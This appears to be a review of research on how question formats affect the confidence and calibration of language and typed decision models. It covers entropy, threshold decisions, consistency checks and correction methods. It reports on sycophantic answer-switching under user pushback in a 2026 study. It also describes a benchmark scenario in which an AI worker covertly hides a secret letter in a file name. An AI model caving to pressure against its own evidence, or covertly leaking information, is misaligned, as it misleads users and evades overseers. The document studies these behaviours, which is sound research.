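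*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* starts from these coherent preferences and tests whether they affect other behavior. Across seven newer models and four groups of outcomes, including policies and lives saved in different countries, the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of unseen comparisons. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Each model was told that if its text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

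Judges who could not see the promise preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (interval 48.7% to 53.6%). A direct appeal to try hard produced the better text in 76.8% of cases, so the writing could respond to other cues. The preferences were consistent across comparisons but had no detectable effect as incentives. They might still guide the model's own choices between outcomes, which this experiment did not test.

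The answer format can change how strong a model's preference looks. In a small experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared 12 tasks that they might be asked to do, answering either in free text or in a structured form that required a choice. The fitted scores had the same sign in both versions but sometimes very different sizes, partly because the models often declined to choose between two harmful tasks in free text.

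### The missing test of all three formats

No published study seems to have asked a language model about the same items in all three formats and reported an uncertainty for each. The 2023 moral survey measured entropy for direct and compare questions but had no rank question. Godfrey and colleagues used ratings and rankings and judged them by the quality of the search results. Khan and colleagues had models both rate and compare pairs of cover letters. The study of judgment distributions described earlier used all three formats for grading but evaluated them mainly by accuracy.

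Any claim that ranking makes models more or less certain than comparing therefore relies on results from different items, models and measures. Researchers could test this fairly simply with the three actions in the shoplifter dilemma. They could ask for one choice, three separate ratings, three comparisons and a full ranking, and repeat each question in every order of the options. They could then calculate the same pairwise probabilities from each format and split the pooled entropy as before.

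The rankings would be especially useful for testing whether a model switches between several preference orders. If it does, its rankings should form separate clusters, even where its comparisons look like ordinary indecision. Noise around a single order should instead produce rankings that mostly resemble that order.

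## Which format gives the most accurate probabilities?

If a model gives an event a probability of 0.84 in one format and 0.97 in another, at least one number is wrong, because the same information supports only one correct probability. The gap doesn't show which number is closer to the truth, and both may be far from it. Comparing the formats' accuracy requires questions whose true probabilities are known.

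Several research groups built such questions in the fall of 2026, mostly to test typed decision models, which return a probability for each declared option instead of text. No format was the most accurate for every system or task. The groups mainly compared two direct formats: a separate yes/no question about each option, and a single Choice among all of them. None tested a rank question.

### How much error a disagreement reveals

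Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, got the two numbers above from Jev with a problem about four groups of objects, which contain 67, 85, 9 and 79 objects. A sensor gives a particular reading for objects in these groups with probabilities of 1/2, 9/10, 1 and 1/2 respectively, and it has given that reading for an object picked at random from the whole population. Multiplying each count by its probability gives weights of 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5, so the probability that the object is in one of the first two groups is (33.5 + 76.5)/158.5 = 0.694. Jev answered 0.84 to the yes/no question and 0.97 to the two-option Choice.

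Both answers are too high, by 0.146 and 0.276, which is 0.211 on average. For any two answers p and p′ and a true probability q,

average error = |p − p′|/2 + the distance from q to the range between p and p′.

In the example, the two terms are 0.065 and 0.146. Someone who doesn't know the true probability can calculate only the first, which is less than a third of the error.

Across 1,000 such problems, the visible part made up 52% of the average error for Jev and 11% for the open model Kev. Kev was more consistent than Jev but less accurate. Its two formats differed by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.19 for Jev, but its average error was 0.29, compared with 0.19 for Jev.

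The format also affected what a program would do with the answer. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and passing the case to a person has a loss of 0.10. To minimize expected loss, the program answers only if its confidence is at least 0.90. It therefore passes the case on at a confidence of 0.84 but answers yes at 0.97, where the expected loss is the true probability of being wrong, 0.306. Switching between the two formats changed the action on 32.8% of the problems for Jev and 14.9% for Kev.

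### A bag of tokens asked in two ways

Zhou and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in November 2026, covering ten hosted systems and three small open models. The hosted systems included two versions of Jev and gpt-6-luna, which OpenAI offers through its Decisions API. The questions were about 100 bags of colored tokens, 100 histograms of product ratings and 100 chat logs that record when customers first became angry. The counts in each text determine the exact answers.

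The bag introduced earlier, with 12 red tokens out of 20, also holds 5 green, 2 blue and 1 yellow. A program can ask four yes/no questions, such as "Is the drawn token red?", or one Choice among the four colors. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with made-up answers:

| | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | – |
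| Four yes/no questions | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| One four-way Choice | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.150 |

The yes/no answers are off by 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, an average error of 0.075. The Choice is off by twice as much. Its entropy is also too low, at 0.62 bits when the true value is 1.49, so the draw looks much more predictable than it is.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often these errors would change a decision. A program acts when a probability exceeds a threshold, and they counted a decision as wrong if the exact probability would have led to a different one. They used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for each of the four colors, which gives 20 decisions per bag. In the example, the yes/no answers lead to one wrong decision, because 0.20 for blue exceeds the 0.1 threshold but the true probability, 0.10, does not. The Choice leads to two wrong decisions,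 for green at 0.1 and red at 0.7. Assigning 0.25 to every color, regardless of what is in the bag, leads to four.

The baseline for the whole study was a rule that always gives the options equal probabilities. It got 13.9% of decisions wrong over the three tasks. gpt-6-luna got 0.1% wrong with yes/no questions and 16.5% wrong with the Choice format. A developer who tested only one of these formats could therefore judge the model to be almost perfect or worse than the baseline, depending on which one they tested.

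The hosted system d1 and two of the open models did worse than the baseline in both formats. In most such cases the answers were on the wrong scale, not random. Every hosted system tended to give higher probabilities to more likely events, with rank correlations of at least 0.72 in both formats, but its probabilities could still fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Only the open model open-lumma gave answers almost unrelated to the truth.

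The main bags favored no color overall, so Zhou and colleagues checked the baseline with another set in which red was usually the most common. They estimated the base rates from half of those bags. Of the nine hosted systems they retested, three still did worse than this baseline in the Choice format, but none did worse in both formats.

### The better format changes

The table gives the average error of yes/no questions, followed by that of the Choice, for six of the systems.

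| System | Bags | Histograms | Chat logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 0.001 / 0.161 | 0.000 / 0.160 | 0.000 / 0.154 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.034 / 0.210 | 0.042 / 0.203 | 0.033 / 0.195 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.030 / 0.037 | 0.038 / 0.040 | 0.041 / 0.042 |
| d1 | 0.136 / 0.224 | 0.178 / 0.235 | 0.399 / 0.262 |
| microsoft-decision-1 | 0.122 / 0.109 | 0.155 / 0.079 | 0.191 / 0.040 |
| pplx-decider-v1.2 | 0.117 / 0.054 | 0.095 / 0.050 | 0.162 / 0.036 |

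On the bags, yes/no questions were measurably more accurate for seven of the 13 systems and the Choice for four. For four systems, including d1, yes/no questions were better on one task and the Choice on another. This could be because the tasks have different subjects, or because the bag questions are about single colors while the histogram and chat log questions are about cumulative events such as "at least 3 stars".

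A model update can also remove the difference between formats. On the bags, the Choice error fell from 0.210 in Jev 1.13 to 0.037 in Jev 1.14, while the yes/no errors hardly changed. Always using yes/no questions with Jev, which was good advice for the older version, therefore makes little difference for the newer one on these tasks.

For d1-ultra, the more accurate format changed between runs. In its first run, yes/no questions were more accurate on the bags. About 11 days later, Zhou and colleagues sent the same questions twice more under the same model name. One run showed no clear difference, and in the other the Choice was more accurate. Neither they nor a customer could tell whether the provider had changed the model or only the software that serves it. For most of the other retested systems, the more accurate format didn't change on any task.

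### Three remedies that need no labels

Exactly one color was drawn, so the true probabilities of the four colors sum to one. A developer can check whether the yes/no answers also sum to one without knowing any of the true probabilities. If the answers for k options sum to a total that differs from one by D, the average error is at least D/k, because the individual errors must add up to at least D. The yes/no answers in the example sum to 1.3, so their average error is at least 0.3/4 = 0.075. The actual average error is exactly 0.075 because all four answers are too high.

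A model can pass the check and still give inaccurate probabilities. For example, if it answers 0.25 for every color of every bag, its answers for each bag sum to one whatever the bag contains. The check is also uninformative for an ordinary Choice, because its probabilities sum to one by construction.

gpt-6-luna failed the check badly when Zhou and colleagues asked about each of the four colors as a Choice, such as between "The drawn token is red" and "The drawn token is a colour other than red". The four probabilities should sum to one, but their sum was off by 1.76 on average, so the average error per answer must have been at least 0.44. For yes/no questions about the same colors, the sum was off by 0.00.

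But the check did not help choose a format. For each of nine hosted systems, Zhou and colleagues used it to pick whichever of these two forms had a sum closer to one. The average error on the bags was 0.121, compared with 0.120 for always using yes/no questions. Even a perfect selection would have reached only 0.119. On a task with human judgments, a perfect selection would have lowered the error from 0.184 to 0.176, but the check achieved none of that reduction.

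Another remedy is to rebuild the Choice from the yes/no answers by dividing each by their sum. In the example, dividing by 1.3 gives 0.54, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.08, with an average error of 0.040, lower than in either original format. On the real bags, rebuilding lowered the Choice's error for 10 of the 13 systems and raised it for none. An early review by Tang and Zheng mentions a study of simulated populations in which Jev's rescaled yes/no answers were much better calibrated than its Choice.

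The human judgments came from ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with 100 annotations each. Annotators judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or might or might not be true. Zhou and colleagues used 800 pairs and took the share of annotators who chose each label as the reference. On these pairs, rebuilding made five systems less accurate, although it had made all five more accurate on the bags.

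For four of the five models, the yes/no answers were already worse than the Choice before the division. For gpt-6-luna, the yes/no error was 0.306 and the Choice error was 0.260, the reverse of its results on all three counting tasks. For the fifth model, microsoft-decision-1, the division made the yes/no answers worse than the Choice. One plausible reason for the reversal is that the reference comes from people who each chose one label, which resembles a Choice more than three separate yes/no questions. A person might accept both "follows" and "might be true" for a borderline pair if asked about each alone. The reference also measures disagreement between people, not a true probability like 12/20.

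Averaging the two formats looks safer, and there is a proof in its favor. If m is the midpoint of answers p and p′, then

[(p − q)² + (p′ − q)²]/2 = (p − p′)²/4 + (m − q)².

The midpoint therefore has a lower squared error than a format picked at random, unless the two answers agree. But it can be less accurate than the better of the two formats, and it can lead to worse decisions. In the sensor problem, the midpoint of 0.84 and 0.97 is 0.905, just high enough for the program to answer yes, with an expected loss of 0.306. If the program had used the yes/no answer alone, it would have passed the case on, with a loss of only 0.10.

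Over all 1,000 problems, Chen and Li found that Jev's average cost was 0.0965 with yes/no questions, 0.1705 with the Choice and 0.0989 with the midpoint. Averaging protects well against picking the wrong format, but a developer who knows which format is better should use that one. Passing on every case would have given an average cost of 0.1000, only 0.0035 more than the best option.

### Temperature scaling with labeled data

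*Temperature scaling* did work on the human judgments. It takes the logarithms of the probabilities a model has returned, uses them as the scores in the temperature formula, and fits T to labeled data. This changes the probabilities but not which option is the most likely. With T = 2, for example, a probability of 0.9 for one of two options becomes 0.75.

Zhou and colleagues fitted the temperature T separately for each system on 395 of the sentence pairs and tested it on the other 405. The average error of the Choice fell from 0.201 to 0.163, with a measurable drop for all 13 systems. On the bags, every system except open-lumma had at least one format that beat the baseline once its temperature was fitted. Fitting T requires labeled data, however. Each sentence pair had 100 annotations, and few developers have nearly that many for their own cases.

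A single temperature may also not suit every question. In *TypedBench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) had Jev assign priorities to support tickets by a rule stated in full in the question. Jev was underconfident, and the best temperature was 0.66, which raises the probability of its top answer. They then removed a piece of information from the tickets so that two priority levels fitted equally well. The right probability for each was 0.5, but Jev gave its top level 0.89 on average. A temperature of 0.66 would make this overconfidence worse, so no single temperature can suit both sets of tickets.

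### Where the other audits agree and clash

Jev's yes/no advantage appears in more than one test. In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Riccardo Porcedda gave Jev 92 problems with exact answers, in 365 wordings. The average error was 0.08 for yes/no questions, 0.11 for a ten-level Score and 0.24 for a Choice between "True" and "False". Zhou and colleagues found similar figures for Jev 1.13. Chen and Li also found lower costs with yes/no questions for that version, but slightly lower costs with the Choice for Kev.

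Porcedda suggests that Jev's Choice leaves out a third answer, "I don't know". Suppose Jev internally gives True 0.400, uncertain 0.367 and False 0.233. If the Choice drops the uncertain part and rescales the rest, True gets 0.400/0.633 = 0.632. Porcedda estimated the uncertain part from the Score answers and reversed the rescaling, which lowered the Choice's average error from 0.236 to 0.120.

The correction is useful, but the explanation for it is doubtful. The formula takes the whole uncertain part out of False's share, so it can only push answers toward True, and it isn't clear why real uncertainty would work in only one direction. A bias toward the word "True" could produce the same skew, although Jev 1.13's Choice did about as badly with the names of colors. Porcedda presents the hidden answer as a description of the outputs, not as a finding about Jev's internals. The correction would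 also need refitting for Jev 1.14, whose Choice has much less error to correct.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found a fault in the yes/no format without using any correct answers. They took 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies, and asked Jev about each label separately. The three "yes" probabilities should sum to 1, but they averaged 1.14. Jev's yes/no and Choice probabilities for the same label differed by 0.091. Dividing the yes/no probabilities by their sum left a difference of 0.096, so the two formats also disagree about how to divide the probability among the labels.

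Results on ordinary labeled data also suggest that yes/no questions give less accurate probabilities. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports a median calibration error of 0.028 across datasets for Jev's Choice answers. When Jev answered a separate yes/no question for each of 28 emotions, it said yes too readily and the error was 0.168. Usually only one or two emotions apply to a text, and a model asked about one emotion at a time can't take that into account. The two errors come from different datasets, so the gap between them may not be due to format alone.

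Sharma and colleagues asked six models whether a customer was angry, first as a yes/no question and then as a Choice between yes and no, and got nearly the same probabilities. None of Jev's 500 answers changed. These results seem to contradict the findings above, but Jev answered every question correctly and was nearly certain in both formats, so its probabilities could differ only slightly. Jev was less consistent where it was less confident. When Li and colleagues compared a statement with its negation, the sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from one by an average of 0.14 where it was least confident and 0.02 where it was most confident.

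That explanation is incomplete because the open model Laya's probabilities barely moved even though it was right on only 84% to 90% of the anger questions. Some models may really treat the two forms alike, but not all do, as gpt-6-luna's failure on its two-way color questions shows.

The audits also disagree on whether Jev is overconfident or underconfident. Sharma and colleagues found it underconfident on nearly all their questions, while *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* found it overconfident on 20 of 22 datasets. The difference probably comes from the questions. Sharma and colleagues generated their cases from explicit rules, and Jev got most of them right, so any probability much below 1 counted as underconfident. Real datasets contain harder cases and disputed labels. A developer therefore can't assume that Jev will err in the same direction on both kinds of question,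 let alone by the same amount.

Even within one question type, rewording the priority rule moved Jev's accuracy between 71% and 95%. Using the probabilities could also make decisions worse. When the penalty for rating a ticket too low was twice the penalty for rating it too high, choosing the level with the lowest expected penalty more than doubled Jev's actual penalty compared with taking its top answer. The probabilities were underconfident, so this method changed ratings that had been correct.

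### When the right answer is missing

A Choice returns probabilities that sum to one even if every option is wrong. The usual safeguard is to add an option such as "None". *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (Zhong, Li and Lai, 2026) tested this safeguard with 100 sums of the form a + b − c. Each sum came with three candidate answers, with or without the right one among them. The table shows how often Jev was fully correct.

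| Format | Right answer present | Right answer absent |
|---|---|---|
| One Choice among the candidates and "None" | 99% | 7% |
| A true/false Choice for each candidate | 61% | 27% |
| A yes/no question for each candidate | 97% | 99% |

In one test, the problem was 674 + 27 − 60, which equals 641, and the candidate answers 642, 639 and 644 were all wrong. Both Choice formats accepted 639, while the yes/no questions correctly rejected all three. The true/false Choice and the yes/no question had the same wording and differed only in the declared question type. Renaming the "None" option didn't help.

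Jev had enough information to reject the wrong numbers. When the request included the result of the sum, all three formats gave perfect results. When the calculation took one operation instead of two, the "None" option worked 66% of the time, and it always worked on refund policies and logical eligibility questions. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the failure depends on calculation.

"None" also tended to get more probability when the right answer was missing, though rarely enough to be the top choice. Rejecting the list whenever "None" had a probability of at least 0.03 raised correct rejections from 7% to 79%, while accuracy with the right answer present fell only from 99% to 97%. Zhong and colleagues chose this threshold using 20 separate problems. For purchase totals, the same threshold lowered accuracy more, from 94% to 86%. Calculations with times needed a threshold of 0.13.

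Calculation may not fully explain the results. Sharma and colleagues removed the correct department from the options for 54 support tickets, a task with no arithmetic. Jev chose "none of the above" for 56% of them, while three versions of Kev chose it for 93% to 98%. Without that option, Jev's average confidence fell from 0.99 on ordinary tickets to 0.89, while that of Kev's largest version fell from 0.91 to 0.43. A confidence threshold would therefore catch many of the tickets with no correct option for Kev, but few for Jev.

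### Do the results apply to models that answer in text?

A language model's calibration depends on the question format, a problem older than typed decision models. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues for this point, which has held up although the models of that time are now outdated.

Typed and ordinary models may behave alike, because many open typed models are language models whose option probabilities come from the usual token scores. Tang and Zheng found no evidence that typed output itself makes a model more accurate. In the closest comparison they report, researchers trained one 4-billion-parameter model to write its answers and another to return typed probabilities. After temperature scaling, both had a calibration error of 0.05.

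But there are several ways to get a probability from a text model, and they can err in opposite directions. Li and colleagues also put their questions to Qwen3.8-27B. When they read its first-token probabilities, it answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, and the probabilities of the three labels summed to 0.71. When the model wrote its probabilities as numbers, it answered "no" to both in only 10 pairs and "yes" to both in 47. Jev's excess of "yes" answers is therefore of little use for predicting how a text model will answer.

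Option labels are another source of error. Chen and Li read the answer tokens of Qwen3.5-4B and found that its probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to about 1.80 instead of 1. Swapping the order of "yes" and "no" along with their answer codes cut the excess from 0.80 to 0.44. They also ran the same model at a different numerical precision. At a deferral cost of 0.10, the Choice format led to decisions with lower loss than yes/no questions in one setup and higher loss in the other. The inputs may also have differed, so precision isn't necessarily the cause, but the model alone evidently didn't determine which format was better.

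Reasoning can remove some of the failures. Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning solved all the arithmetic lists that Zhong and colleagues had given Jev, including those without a right answer. The models are different, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight typed decision models with eight models that generate text. It used three invented worlds with exact probabilities, in which a model reads a memo about a paper under review, a company's debts or a possible leak. In the leak world, an AI worker may have hidden a secret letter at a certain position in a file name, with a prior probability of 1/2. Suppose the secret is one of eight letters and the letter at that position is among them. A leak always produces such a match, and without a leak the probability of a match is 8/26, so the probability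 of a leak is 1/(1 + 8/26) = 0.765. The memo doesn't explain the trick, so the models had to infer it from 25 solved examples.

Text models gave the most accurate probabilities in all three worlds: GPT-5.6 Terra for the papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the debts and the leaks. The typed models' advantage was price. They made up ten of the 14 cases in which no cheaper model was as accurate. Dai and colleagues asked for one probability per case, so their results can't show which format works best for a text model. Their worlds would be a good place to test this, because the answers require more than dividing two counts given in the text.

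## How should a confidence score be read, and can format effects be corrected?

People who act on a model's confidence rarely know the true probabilities, and they usually see only one number from one question format. They may conclude that the model strongly favors one answer, that it lacks the information to answer, that its confidence is above a threshold, or that it is more confident than another model. Any of these conclusions can be wrong, but some simple checks help.

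### Low entropy and firm views

A model can look certain in one format and reverse its decision in another. For example, a model might choose to call the police with probability 0.97 when that action is listed first, but 0.30 when it is listed second. The entropy is then 0.19 bits for the first order and 0.95 bits when the two orders are pooled.

Repeating an identical request does not reveal format effects. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, compared four typed decision models with three text models on decisions about tables, such as whether a table supports a claim. They sent each request in its original form and then rewrote it, for example by reversing the options or reordering the columns. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which OpenAI built on its text model GPT-6 Luna, always made the same decision when the request was identical. When the options were reversed,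 it changed 23% of its classifications. Even among classifications to which it had given a probability of at least 0.8, 14% changed. Almost all the changes were to the option now listed first.

Repeating identical requests is still a necessary control. The text model GPT-6 Luna changed 13.7% of its classifications when the options were reversed and 13.3% when the identical request was repeated, so chance explains almost all of the apparent order effect. Evidence of a firm view therefore requires low entropy and the same answer in several formats.

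### High entropy and ignorance

A well-informed model should be uncertain about the color of a token drawn from a mixed bag, and also when the question leaves out a fact that decides the answer. Suppose the model knows that the shop's policy is to call the police for thefts above $50. If the question doesn't mention the value of the goods, and values above and below the threshold are equally likely, the model should split its answers evenly, with an entropy of 1 bit. Adding that the goods cost $80 should bring the entropy to zero, even though the model knew the policy in both cases.

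Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Relationship between Prompts and Response Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical account of this effect. They treat a prompt as a partial description of a concept, and prove that uncertainty about the content of the response falls as the prompt includes more of the concept's relevant attributes. The proof makes the unrealistic assumption that the model has perfectly learned how prompts, concepts and responses relate, but their experimental results are consistent with its conclusion. They also found that adding information about a different concept can increase uncertainty, so a longer prompt does not always reduce it.

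This suggests a way to find out why the entropy is high. If adding a fact about the case lowers it, the question was incomplete. If adding the policy itself lowers it, the model probably hadn't learned the policy or hadn't applied it. If neither lowers it, the question may have no clear answer, or the format may be the cause.

### Moving a threshold to another format

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much a confidence score depends on the text before the answer. They tested five open models on each of four question sets. For each question, they kept the model's answer fixed and computed its score, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, after different prompts. The model had produced the answer in response to a prompt asking for a short guess and a probability. The score averaged 0.732 after that prompt and 0.149 after the bare question. At these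 averages, a program that accepts answers scoring above 0.5 would accept an answer after the first prompt and reject the same answer after the second.

Rescaling the scores would not correct for the prompt's effect, because the prompt also changed their order. The average AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction, while moving the word "Answer:" made little difference.

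Lettered answers were less sensitive to the prompt. In a multiple-choice version, where even the simplest prompt asked for only a letter, changing the prompt moved the calibration error by at most 0.057 for four of the five models. The risk therefore seems greatest when a model answers in free text, although the typed models described earlier show that declaring the options doesn't remove it.

A confidence score also depends on the source of the answer. Kim and Kang had each model answer every question under two prompts, then scored both answers under one of them. The answer written under that prompt scored 0.187 higher on average. A developer who uses a model to check another system's answers should therefore set the threshold using answers from that system.

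### Comparing two models

Suppose one model chooses to call the police with a probability of 0.9 in the A/B form and 0.6 in the Compare form, while another does so with a probability of 0.8 in both. Judged by entropy, the first model looks more certain than the second in the A/B form (0.47 bits against 0.72) but less certain in the Compare form (0.97 bits against 0.72).

The question format can also change which model is more accurate. When Zhou and colleagues asked yes/no questions about bags of tokens, gpt-6-luna had an average error of 0.001 and the hosted model clef-flash had 0.092. With a Choice among the colors, gpt-6-luna's error was 0.161 and clef-flash's was 0.093. A buyer who plans to use one format should compare the models in that format, while a general claim about which model is more certain or more accurate needs results from several formats.

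### Entropy and resistance to pushback

Despite these problems, entropy helps predict some of a model's later behavior. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business. They sampled 100 answers to each question (50 for GPT-5.4) and computed the entropy of those answers over the question's ten options. They then had the model choose among four of the options, suggested a fifth that was always wrong, and asked the model to keep its answer or switch. The table gives the average share of questions on which the models switched.

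| Subject | Entropy of zero | Entropy above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Entropy was measured on a question with ten options and switching on one with four, so the link between them was not just a property of one prompt. However, harder questions may both raise the entropy and make a wrong suggestion more plausible, so the result doesn't prove that uncertainty causes switching. The effect also varied a lot. For Granite 4.1 30B, the switching rates in medical diagnosis were almost equal for questions with zero entropy and those with entropy above zero, at 25.2% and 25.4%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate in economics rose from 7.0% to 77.2%, but the overall rate of 9.9% implies that only about 35 of the 844 questions had entropy above zero.

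Qwen 2.5 32B changed its answer under pressure on 49% of the diagnosis questions for which its entropy was zero. Guo and colleagues call this pure sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user despite absolute certainty. "Absolute certainty" is too strong, since a model that gives an answer with probability 0.99 has a 37% chance of repeating it 100 times in a row.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

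If a model's answers to the same question in two formats conflict, this can warn of an error, and the check requires no labeled data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev*, tested this on typed decision models called JevK5, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The main test used HaluEval, a dataset in which a model judges whether a response to a given context contains made-up content. The researchers asked each model whether the response contained such content, then whether it was factually correct, and finally gave it a Choice question with those two descriptions as the options.

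All three answers were converted to the probability of made-up content, so a consistent model would give the same number each time. The table shows the average differences on 6,000 responses.

| Model | Positive and reversed question | Positive question and Choice | Reversed question and Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.186 | 0.247 | 0.113 |
| 4B | 0.136 | 0.113 | 0.069 |
| 9B | 0.089 | 0.097 | 0.069 |

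The gap between the positive and reversed questions predicted wrong decisions with an AUROC of 0.91. Liu and colleagues don't say which model this figure is for, so it's unclear whether the gap predicts errors equally well for all three model sizes.

Part of this success follows from arithmetic. If the positive question gives 0.8 and the reversed one gives 0.3, the answers fall on opposite sides of 0.5, so exactly one must be wrong. A conflict is still a good reason to have a person check the case. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, since Kev was more consistent than Jev in Chen and Li's test but less accurate.

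The formats also conflicted on other tasks. In one, the models chose between two answers and "unable to answer", and separately judged whether the question had an answer. The two decisions contradicted each other on 37% of questions for the 2B model, 27% for the 4B and 17% for the 9B.

### Training a correction

Liu and colleagues also built a calibrator to reduce the disagreement. It is a small network added to the unchanged model. It takes a compressed version of the model's internal state and the original probabilities, and adds a correction to each option's score before the scores become probabilities. Its training penalizes both wrong answers and differences between formats.

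Each correction lies between −1 and 1, which limits which errors the calibrator can fix. In a two-option question, the largest correction changes the odds by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, so it would still be the top answer after that correction, with a probability of about 0.55.

The next table shows the effect on HaluEval, which was used in training, and on AG News, which was not. AG News is a set of news articles in four categories. The HaluEval gap is between the positive and reversed questions. The AG News distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the Choice and rescaled yes/no answers over the four categories.

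| Model | HaluEval gap | HaluEval accuracy | AG News distance | AG News accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.183 → 0.087 | 65.0% → 79.0% | 0.439 → 0.182 | 84.9% → 87.4% |
| 4B | 0.136 → 0.058 | 71.8% → 82.8% | 0.241 → 0.172 | 84.1% → 84.1% |
| 9B | 0.086 → 0.057 | 71.2% → 81.0% | 0.225 → 0.094 | 88.0% → 89.8% |

On HaluEval, accuracy rose by 10 to 14 percentage points. On AG News, the formats moved closer together for all three models, but accuracy rose by only 2.5, 0.04 and 1.7 points. The abstract's figure of 2.97% for the 2B model is a relative increase. The introduction also cites a rise in accuracy from 77.7% to 98.5% alongside that model's smaller HaluEval gap, but the rise comes from a different task, which involves harmful texts.

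Some inconsistencies grew on the new task. For the 2B and 9B models, adding descriptions to the category names changed the Choice probabilities more after calibration than before. The accuracy gains may come from training on the right answers rather than from making the formats agree. The calibrator needs labeled examples and access to the model's internal state, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

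### Which answers change when a table is rewritten

Format effects are largest when a model is close to undecided, so a low option probability can also be a warning sign.

Zhang, Ye and Zha found this pattern when they rewrote tables without changing their content, for example by reordering the columns or replacing an array of numbers with sentences. The models had to classify each row of a dataset, for example by predicting whether a blood donor would donate again. For the typed models, confidence is the probability of the chosen option. For the text models, it is the share of ten sampled answers that match the original decision.

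| Model | Decisions changed by at least one rewrite | Same share among the most confident 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 34% | 0.9% |
| Clef | 32% | 1.4% |
| Kev-27B | 32% | 3.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 40% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 43% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | 26.8% |

For every model, about a third or more of the decisions changed, but overall performance often barely changed because gains and losses canceled out. GPT-6 Luna's figures include a good deal of random variation because it often changed its answer when the same request was repeated. The text models' stated confidence was usually a worse guide than their repeated answers.

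Confidence predicted instability better than it predicted error. For the typed models, its AUROC on this task was 0.82 to 0.87 for changed decisions and 0.59 to 0.74 for wrong ones. On row classification and the detection of unusual samples, 17% to 23% of all decisions were wrong but stayed the same under every rewrite. Confidence in these decisions was almost as high as in the stable, correct ones, so neither rewriting nor low confidence would expose the errors.

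The pattern suggests re-asking only the doubtful cases. Zhang, Ye and Zha re-sent the least confident quarter of the rows in four other table formats, which adds an average of one request per row. For three of the typed models, this achieved 79% to 89% of the improvement from re-asking every row. Most of the gain came from replacing the original array of numbers, and the best alternative format alone did about as well as all five combined. Re-asking made Kev-27B slightly worse, so it is worth looking for a better format first.

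### Averaging over wordings

*Prompt sensitivity* is the tendency of a model's answers to change with irrelevant details of the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that this sensitivity doesn't disappear in larger models. The paper divides the remedies into those that change the model's training and those that change only how people use the finished model. Most users can apply only the second kind, and the simplest of these is to average over several wordings of the prompt.

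Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested whether it is better to draw a fixed number of samples from one wording of a question or from several. They paraphrased 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and took six or twelve answers per question. For example, twelve answers could all come from one wording, or two could come from each of six wordings. To measure uncertainty, they converted each answer to a point in space, with similar meanings close together, and computed the total variance of the points. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers with twelve samples.

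| Model and questions | One wording | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 Base 7B, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 Base 7B, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |

For GPT-3.5, six answers from six wordings did slightly better than twelve answers from one, with an AUROC of 0.849 on TriviaQA. The gain depends on the measure. With ordinary entropy and twelve samples, using six wordings instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.774 to 0.792 on TriviaQA but left it at about 0.54 on Natural Questions. Cox and colleagues describe the gains as better calibration, but AUROC measures only the order of the scores. The models are old, so the exact gains may not apply to current ones.

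The total variance splits into variance within wordings and variance between wordings, much like the pooled entropy. The *prompt sensitivity ratio* is the variance between wordings divided by the total. Even if wording has no effect, the expected ratio is about 1/n with n answers per wording, because averages of a few random answers differ by chance.

For TriviaQA, with six answers to each of two wordings, the ratio was 0.34 for the base version of Llama 2 and 0.38 for the chat version, compared with 0.17 expected by chance. With two answers to each of six wordings, the ratios were 0.53 and 0.54, compared with 0.50 expected by chance. The second pair is larger but much closer to chance, so anyone reporting this ratio should also report the number of answers per wording.

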